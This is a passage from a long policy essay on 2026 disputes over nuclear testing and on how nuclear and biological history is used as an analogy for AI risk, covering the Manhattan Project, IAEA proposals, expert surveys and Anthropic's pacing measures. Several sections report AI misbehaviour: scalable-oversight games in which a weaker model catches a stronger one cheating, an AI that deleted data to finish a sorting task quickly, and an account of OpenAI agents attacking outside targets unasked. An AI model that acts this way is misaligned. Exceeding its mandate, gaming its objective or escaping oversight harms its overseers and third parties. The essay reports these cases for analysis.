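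The directors of the weapons laboratories must report annually on whether the arsenal remains reliable. *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, by Goodman and Mallin, notes that the directors have certified it every year since 1996, most recently in September 2025. Mallin helped negotiate the test ban treaty and may favor it, but the Hoover Institution also finds that no American official has claimed a technical need to resume testing. Certification is an expert judgment and cannot prove that every warhead would explode as designed, but no director asked for a test in any of those years, although they could have.

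### The dispute in 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025).

The State Department's senior arms control official, DiNanno (2026), gave a broader explanation in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He accused Russia of conducting small explosive tests and China of hiding at least one, on 22 June 2020, in an underground cavity. He also declared the "end of U.S. unilateral restraint". The Washington Times (2026) reported that his colleague Christopher Yeaw said the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if its rivals tested and it did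 not. Yeaw was quoting a former head of the Sandia laboratory. The Joint Chiefs had also used the word "intolerable" in 1949.

The evidence for the alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020 is thin. The monitoring network recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. Its director, Robert Floyd, said they were far below the roughly 500 tons of TNT at which the network can reliably detect a nuclear test, so the data could not show what caused them. Norwegian seismologists found a pattern that fits an explosion but also some earthquakes, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

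If there was a nuclear explosion, estimates of its size depend on whether it took place in a cavity, which Latter had argued would muffle the signal. Yeaw estimated a yield of about 10 tons without a cavity, while figures from a 2012 American scientific review suggest 20. The same review estimated that a cavity in hard rock weakens the signal 20 to 40 times. With such a cavity, the yield could have been between 200 and 800 tons, which would fit DiNanno's claim that China has prepared for tests of hundreds of tons. American officials may have other intelligence, but they have not published it.

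A violation would be more serious if China learned something important from it. The 2012 review, which Liang and the Hoover Institution both draw on, found that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and that tests of up to 1 kiloton could improve some designs. It also found that a country would probably need several much larger tests to deploy a new kind of strategic weapon outside its past experience, and the existing network could detect those.

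In addition, China would probably learn the most from a general return to testing, because it has conducted only 45 known tests, compared with 715 by Russia and 1,030 by the United States. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow the United States and use the opportunity to catch up. This is a strong argument against large American tests even if the accusation against China is true. It does not resolve the complaint that one side may be breaking the rules, but the United States could respond to that in other ways.

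One way is to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study how to recognise decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). Another is to let rivals visit each other's sites. In 2023 the NNSA's head offered to discuss mutual visits to subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, and in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Visits could not establish what happened in 2020, but they would make it harder to hide tests in future.

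Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November 2026 that Russia was keeping its moratorium on nuclear testing but would respond if the United States resumed tests, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). China also says it is observing a moratorium. The Hoover Institution notes that neither country has specified what it counts as a nuclear test, while the United States counts any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. An American test "on an equal basis" could therefore range from the equivalent of two kilograms of TNT to hundreds of tons, depending on what the US government believes Russia and China have done.

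## How the nuclear and biological cases are used as analogies for AI

People often use nuclear comparisons to argue both for racing to build advanced AI and for restraining it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others want to restrain AI with a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects examples of both uses.

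People who use the nuclear or biological cases as analogies for AI claim that something happened in the earlier case and that AI resembles that case. They conclude that the same thing will happen again or that the same policy will work. The argument fails if the history is wrong or if AI lacks whatever caused the earlier result.

### A review of 43 comparisons

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works deal with four problems.

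| Problem | Nuclear material used | Example of a lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The wartime bomb programme, the Baruch Plan | A crisis can briefly make radical proposals respectable |
| International security | Deterrence, arms races | Rivals could deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI data centres |
| International agreements | The IAEA, arms control treaties | Software is hard to inspect, so monitor the chips that run it |
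| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set level |

The review included only works that made a recommendation, so it might have missed writers who studied the nuclear record and decided that it offers no guidance on AI. The 43 works therefore show how researchers use the analogy, but not how often it leads them to the right answer.

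Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence from it and draw warnings from failed plans. The bold nuclear proposals of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally bold proposals for AI.

Warnings, however, depend on how similar the cases are. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to expect a similar AI plan to fail, but only if today's rivals would object for similar reasons. Hatz also counts the discovery that a nuclear policy would not suit AI as a lesson, but researchers mostly discover this by studying AI. Borrowing concepts and bold ideas requires less similarity, because people can borrow an idea without believing that history will repeat itself. For the same reason, the fact that an idea was borrowed is not evidence that it will work.

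### Atmospheric ignition and the "Compton constant"

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system, one that surpasses human abilities, before they release it. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) compares this to the calculations before the Trinity test and reports Tegmark's estimate of a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the probability of losing control the "Compton constant".

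The new paper gives Arthur Compton's figure for the chance of igniting the atmosphere as 3 in 100,000 and describes the story as apocryphal. Pearl Buck's article gave 3 in a million, and PC Gamer, reporting on the paper, gave one in 3 million. The largest of these figures is ninety times the smallest, and there is no sign that anyone calculated any of them.

The demand for a calculation could still be reasonable. But LA-602 could compare energy gained with energy lost because physicists understood the processes involved, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system might escape control. Engels and colleagues instead studied games in which a weaker language model tries to catch a stronger one cheating. They estimate that when the gap in ability is large, oversight would succeed between 9 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the game. They acknowledge that the games are simplified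 and that an estimate for real systems would need more realistic tests.

They also point out that regulators already set numerical limits for other complex machines. In the United States, for example, the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core is supposed to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. This is good evidence that such limits are possible in principle. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and no such records exist for superintelligent systems.

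Engels and colleagues also calculate how long people could expect to keep control if they had to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt at oversight has a probability p of failing permanently, and a new attempt comes every τ years, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after:

τ × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − p) years

If someone makes a new attempt every six months and each has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent in about 34 years. If the chance per attempt is 10 percent, it takes just over 3 years. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same odds, so it ignores anything learned from earlier attempts. After the Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, physicists had strong evidence that the next bomb of that size would not either, but a safe AI model is weaker evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

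The fear of igniting the atmosphere is also used to warn about recklessness. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for ways to slow AI research if necessary. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the Manhattan Project's scientists had thought they might ignite the atmosphere and had gone ahead anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead people to take similar risks with AI.

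A rebuttal posted online in August correctly objected that the physicists had worked through the danger and dismissed it before the test, but it went too far in putting the probability at zero, because the physicists lacked an important measurement. Still, the episode is a better example of developers examining a specific danger and exaggerating it wherever they were unsure than of recklessness, so it supports Tegmark's demand more than Zhao's fear.

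A closer parallel is the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research, much as LA-602 had. But OpenAI relied on tests of what the model did, and had no argument that put a limit on what it could do.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign

The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction and by 1934 had foreseen its use in explosives. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, in 1936 he got the British government to accept the patent so that it would stay secret. After the discovery of fission, he urged other physicists to stop publishing their results. People worried about AI have cited him as proof that someone can foresee a dangerous technology years ahead and make it safer.

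The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, published Katja Grace's study of whether the story was true (MIRI's *New report* (2015)). Grace found that Szilard had "at best limited or ambiguous success", in Hatz's words. His campaign probably contributed to later wartime censorship and made physicists think harder about the uses of their work. But a French team rejected his appeals and published its fission results in 1939, and that one refusal was enough to undermine a voluntary ban.

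Some people propose leaving much of the work on AI safety until just before the most powerful systems arrive, when a leading developer could use its head start to do it. In 2022, Toby Ord replied that Soviet spies had penetrated even Los Alamos, despite its wartime secrecy. If AI secrets leaked at a similar rate, he argued, rivals would be close behind and the leader would have little time for safety work.

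AI secrets may be even harder to keep than nuclear ones. Someone who steals a trained model needs only enough computers to run it, while a spy who stole a bomb design still needed plutonium. Defenders of secrecy can answer that delaying a leak by a year or two might still be valuable, though that depends on whether anyone uses the time, which was Ord's concern.

### The Manhattan Project as a model for a race

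American officials use the Manhattan Project to argue for speed. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which the Energy Department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. The analogy implies that a rival will get the technology first unless the government organises a huge effort.

Gibbons thinks such analogies are leading policy in the wrong direction. She thinks the US government needs "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a wartime sprint is a poor model for creating them. She does find it useful to compare the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. They can decide almost alone to release a model that might harm millions of people, though the harm would come later and less directly, when other people misused the model.

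The economic historian Adam Tooze objects that the story is too comforting, because people remember that the project succeeded and say less about Hiroshima. Tooze (2026), *Against historic normalization*, attributes the main difference to "political economy". Stopping the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas investors have staked enormous sums on AI. Poneman (2024), *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, adds that private companies own most of the technology, so governments have lost the chance to monopolise it. Pausing the Manhattan Project would have required persuading one government, but pausing AI would also require overcoming opposition from companies and shareholders with a great deal to lose.

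Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, examined the reasons atomic bomb scientists gave for continuing their work, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history, and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. Tallarita concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is possible. The similarity is good evidence that intelligent people can persuade themselves to build something they fear, but weaker evidence that nobody can stop them, because governments have since restricted other dangerous work, including some that scientists wanted to do.

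Whether there was a race also matters. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942, so the Americans were racing against a programme that barely existed. American scientists could not have known this at the time, and starting the project may have been a reasonable gamble, like ordering the swine flu vaccine. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having a bomb, yet the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but hardly anyone else did.

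The Common Dreams opinion article *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that the Manhattan Project proves scientists have considerable influence, and therefore a responsibility to use it. But Rotblat's departure did not slow work on the bomb, and Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against the advice of his own scientific committee. AI researchers may have more influence, since companies compete to hire them and most are free to speak in public.

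### The Baruch Plan and the missing Hiroshima

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the proposals for international nuclear control made between 1944 and 1951. They found it encouraging that powerful people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. They infer that a similar shock could open the way for ambitious AI agreements, but warn that this is a single case with a possibly biased record.

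Other researchers focus on why the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 work that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would look just as unfair. Avoiding such an agreement is sensible, but the history only partly supports this advice, because Stalin would probably have rejected fairer terms too.

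Critics of the nuclear analogy argue that there has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. In 1945 everyone could see what the bomb did, while experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Governments may therefore lack the sense of common danger that made it possible to propose the Baruch Plan.

This is a real difference, but Hiroshima did not produce an agreement. Stalin ordered his crash programme within weeks of the bombing, so the shock sped up the race and also inspired plans to stop it. The IAEA was not founded until 1957, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without any comparable disaster. A visible shock may help, but what people conclude from it depends on whether they expect their rivals to cooperate.

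### An atomic energy agency for AI

The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has cited the agency as a model for AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for one on the same scale, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Under this model, international inspectors would audit the largest AI developers much as they now audit enrichment plants.

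The article objects to the nuclear analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology. Few businesses need enriched uranium, so governments can restrict it without disturbing most of the economy, but hospitals, banks and armies may all use the same AI model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that once a developer releases a model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little more. Because no one can recall the copies, an openly released model is harder to control than a stock of uranium, which inspectors can track.

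Supporters reply that inspectors could track hardware instead. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz discusses, compare chips to uranium for this reason, but they admit that chips give off no detectable radiation and that the spread of trained models has no direct nuclear parallel. Tracking chips is therefore much better suited to overseeing the training of new models than to controlling existing ones.

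Critics also cite the IAEA's weak enforcement powers. Its inspectors could not stop the war over Iran's programme. But in 2003 they correctly assessed Iraq's aluminium tubes, which the CIA had misjudged. They had technical specialists, access to the country and no stake in either side's case. An AI agency could have all three without the power to punish anyone, and its findings could still help governments that distrust each other's intelligence services.

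In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), nuclear policy researchers Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that countries should put domestic rules first, calling AI governance at home the harder and more urgent task. The nuclear case fits this advice, since the United States had its own Atomic Energy Commission ten years before the IAEA existed.

### Verifying a limit on AI

The 1963 nuclear test ban suggests that countries can agree to limit activities they can detect. It left out underground explosions, which seismologists could not always identify. An AI agreement might likewise cover very large training runs, which need enough chips and electricity to be noticed, and leave out small ones.

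In a 2023 study that Hatz cites as a counterpoint to the pessimists, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear agreements, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. The test ban's negotiators, by contrast, had to settle the science while drafting the treaty.

However, a nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground that a rival can record from another country. Software gives no such signal, and a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one streaming films. Inspectors would probably need access to the building or the chips, the kind of access Khrushchev refused. Another study in the review draws on a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles to argue that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. That could reduce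 the access inspectors need, but engineers would have to do this work before the agreement.

The test ban did not cover underground tests, and after signing it the United States did all its testing underground. A limit on large AI training runs could similarly push developers to get more from small ones, so the limit would need regular revision.

### Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, held a conference on AI at Asilomar and published a list of 23 principles. The venue recalled the biologists' 1975 conference there. People who cite the biologists' example infer that scientists can recognise a danger early and restrain themselves before governments step in.

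But the biologists had also agreed to stop certain experiments, had set out levels of containment, and depended on a public agency that could withdraw their grants. The 2017 principles, which include a call for developers to cooperate and avoid cutting corners on safety, did not ban any experiments or give anyone the power to enforce the principles. Most frontier AI comes from companies that raise their own money, and the rules that followed the 1975 meeting did not bind companies.

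The method of matching safeguards to estimated risk is easier to transfer to AI, because it doesn't depend on who funds the research. But AI has no equivalent of the bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory, which were an important part of the original scheme. A stolen AI model works just as well on somebody else's computers. Biologists could also relax their rules as evidence of safety came in, partly because *E. coli* K-12 stayed much the same from year to year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so evidence about safety goes out of date much faster.

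### More like nuclear winter than nuclear war

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, arguing that such comparisons encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests that AI is more likely to do harm as a nuclear winter would, through uncertain chains of effects in systems that people depend on. Its examples, which it says have already begun, are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

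A government's choice between these comparisons affects what it prepares for. If it expects a single catastrophe, it will want to prevent that event, perhaps by forbidding a particular kind of system, whereas the prospect of many smaller failures will lead it to pay more attention to resilience. An example of resilience from the nuclear case is grain reserves, which could help countries survive a nuclear winter.

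The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear winter would follow a decision to go to war, while polarisation has no such starting point. It also cannot show that a sudden AI catastrophe is unlikely, because the essay's examples are harms from the systems of the early 2020s, and the people who signed the statement were mostly worried about much more capable ones. A government could take both dangers seriously, just as a planner can worry about both nuclear explosions and the nuclear winter that might follow.

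### Questions for judging an analogy

A reader can first check whether the history is right. Errors often make these stories more useful in an argument. A story in which physicists recklessly risked the planet is a stronger warning than one in which they calculated the risk, and a story in which Szilard succeeded is more inspiring than Grace's account. Checking takes little effort relative to the importance of the decisions people base on such stories.

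The usefulness of an analogy also depends on whether AI shares the conditions that made the original measure work. The test ban relied on signals from nuclear tests that crossed borders, and the recombinant DNA rules relied on research grants. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because a few companies made most of the CFCs. Advanced chips also come from a few companies, so in that respect the protocol may be a better guide to controlling AI hardware than the nuclear agreements. But CFC makers could sell substitutes, while a country that gives up the most capable AI has no equivalent replacement.

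Finally, nuclear history can be used to support opposite conclusions about AI. People who want to slow AI development can cite Germany in 1942 as a sign that a feared rival may not be racing at all, while people who want to speed it up can cite the Soviet Union, which was working on a hydrogen bomb in 1949. Neither case shows what China or any other rival is doing now, so governments have to find that out by other means.

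Writers also disagree about which technology to compare AI to. Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, argues for comparing it to nuclear weapons instead of the Industrial Revolution. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses both comparisons and adds the spread of personal computers and the internet. Makrehchi finds it reassuring that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, from the printing press to the atomic bomb. But people can only look back on disasters that left survivors, so a record of survival would look much the same whether the dangers had been small or people had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the collider reviews.

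## Acting on AI risk before the experts agree

Well-informed people's estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone range from almost zero to more than half. AI companies release more capable models every few months, so governments have to decide before the experts agree whether to restrict the work. In 2026 some of the companies voluntarily began to slow down slightly. Critics said they were doing far too little or acting out of self-interest.

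### Whether a guess can justify a law

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance of extinction from AI. There are no past cases to count, and no theory to calculate from like the one astronomers use for asteroid strikes. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and nobody can check how good that judgment is for events that happen once or never. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

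The two computer scientists favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They also warn that some restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely.

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) argues that governments have long acted on risks they could only guess at, including climate change and pandemics. Tokson, a law professor, recommends maximin for AI, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, because AI's worst case is so bad. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by splitting it into three steps: someone builds AI far more capable than people, the AI's goals conflict with human ones, and it then destroys humanity. He cites precedents for each step. Programs already beat people at chess and Go, an AI system trained to sort data found that deleting the data was quickest, and humans have driven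 other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

These precedents leave a lot of room for opinion. If a reasonable person could put the probability of each step, given the steps before it, anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the product ranges from 0.8 to 51 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a range is too wide for a precise calculation, but a government may not need one. If a safety test is worth running whenever the risk is above 0.1 percent, it is justified anywhere in that range. A permanent ban on advanced AI would sacrifice much more, so the risk needed to justify it might fall inside the range, and the estimates would then not settle whether to impose it. Because it would sacrifice so much, the ban would also fail to meet Gardiner's conditions for using maximin.

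### What the experts disagree about

In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts ran the largest survey so far of AI researchers' opinions on extinction. They questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They worded the question in three ways, but the outcome was always "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

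| What might cause the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than the first row, yet its median is twice as high. The wording evidently affected the answers, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance. Tokson wrote that a majority of AI experts did so, but that is true of only one wording. The researchers answered before AI agents were widely used, so their views may have changed.

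In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts on the reasons behind such answers. The experts fell roughly into two groups, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would seek power and resources. The least worried experts tended to know the least about AI safety research. That might mean that the arguments persuade people who study them, or that only people who are already worried study them.

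In a smaller study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments and discussed them for weeks. Afterwards, the median worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at about 0.1 percent. Ignorance was not the main cause of their disagreement. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer, but even the best of these would close only a small part of the gap. The groups differed much less about the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was therefore about how fast AI would change the world and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

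Experts who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction may still agree about regulation. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, 56 percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

### Whether disagreement is itself a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they treat the disagreement as a sign that AI is an immature field. They argue that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies "grow" their systems by training them, without understanding how the systems work inside, so they can build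 something dangerous while still arguing about the basics.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the disagreement over AI risk with the Manhattan Project, where they think "roughly 100 of 100" scientists would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. Of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are outspoken about the danger, while Yann LeCun dismisses it.

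The comparison confuses how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The Manhattan Project's scientists would probably have agreed that a global nuclear war would be a catastrophe, though nobody polled them about it. Most AI researchers would probably say the same about a hostile superintelligence, but they disagree about whether anyone will build one and whether people could control it.

The scientists who built the atomic bomb also disagreed about what to do with it. In July 1945 the bomb project's Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists about how to use the bomb against Japan. Forty-six percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a chance to surrender, 26 percent wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted whatever was militarily most effective. The rest did not want to use it in the war. Ten years later, when physicists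 understood the bomb very well, scientists disagreed about whether its fallout was killing people. Disagreement about a technology's effects therefore does not prove that its builders don't understand it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that disagreement should not reassure anyone. But an immature field isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Biologists knew little about the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1974, and most of the experiments they feared turned out to be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that disagreement does not prove their thesis, and advise readers to judge the arguments themselves.

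### Whether the disputes will end in time

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) argues that people should pause AI development now because the main disputes won't be settled until it is too late to change course. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether this happens.

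He says the 50 percent is a way of showing that fundamental debates are unresolved, not a precise figure. But unresolved debates don't automatically imply a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. For example, if three independent things each had a 50 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of catastrophe would be 12.5 percent if it required all three, or 87.5 percent if any one were enough.

His case for acting early depends less on that number than on timing, as in Collingridge's dilemma. According to 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, he thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. His largest uncertainty is whether AI will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at "fuzzy" ones. He thinks the companies' plans for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) might work, but he sees no compelling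 evidence that they will still work once systems surpass people. Researchers may settle the question about fuzzy tasks in time by watching how AI improves at them, but they can't fully test control of superhuman systems before such systems exist.

Other specialists expect even less time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) takes a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement, the idea behind such forecasts that AI systems will build better AI systems ever faster.

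In 2025, researchers debated how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In February, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s had also asked for more evidence, and some dangers leave little evidence until they do harm. In July, in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence as the basis for AI policy, but added that policy should also produce more evidence. They proposed more testing before release, more openness from companies and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws.

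The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and his colleagues listed 15 ways for governments to gather evidence about AI risks, and several overlap with Bommasani's proposals. Both lists address the problem that AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own products, as the Atomic Energy Commission did about fallout. The groups differ mainly about what to do while governments gather that evidence. A rule that only requires companies to report what they find is easy to justify before experts agree, because it costs little and could help settle the dispute, but the same argument does not justify a rule that stops the work.

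### The July letter

By the summer of 2026, the people calling for precaution included many who build AI systems. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

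The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not mention extinction or say which tools they wanted, what evidence should trigger a slowdown or who should decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on the size of the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz also quotes Soares, who called the letter progress but "softpedaling". Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way AI experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close the bridge at once.

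That comparison is fair about the size of the risk, but people can use another bridge or a ferry while engineers inspect the first. No single order can stop AI development everywhere, so the signatories wanted to prepare the tools for slowing it first. Their request is a cheap precaution that preserves the option to slow down. The money would be poorly spent only if nobody ever needed to slow down, or if having the tools tempted governments to misuse them.

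The letter is weak evidence of what AI developers in general think. An early count quoted by Mowshowitz, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of the Google total. People who did not sign may have disagreed, feared trouble at work or never seen the letter. But the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind, who know the unreleased systems and have money and careers at stake in rapid progress.

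### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's measures

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter, and in September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. He argued this partly because AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, as it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

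Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. Now, he argued, "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a delay now has an option value that it lacked in 2023, because researchers could use the time to learn more about alignment.

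In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace development. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

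He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. He suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

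Two groups of forecasters estimated how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
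| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The training delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Waiting has more effect if companies do it with every new model, though researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. At the rate in the 60-day forecast, gaining one year would require waiting nearly six months for each model, so the waits would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

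The two forecasts are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. The project's staff also favour a pause, so they have no reason to make small steps look large. Lifland describes the estimates for the waits as highly uncertain and thinks the training delay estimate is slightly too low. Even at five times that estimate, the delay would gain only 10 to 15 days.

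### Too weak, needless or self-serving

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait nearly worthless. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits add only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, whereas Amodei thinks one or two extra years would help a great deal.

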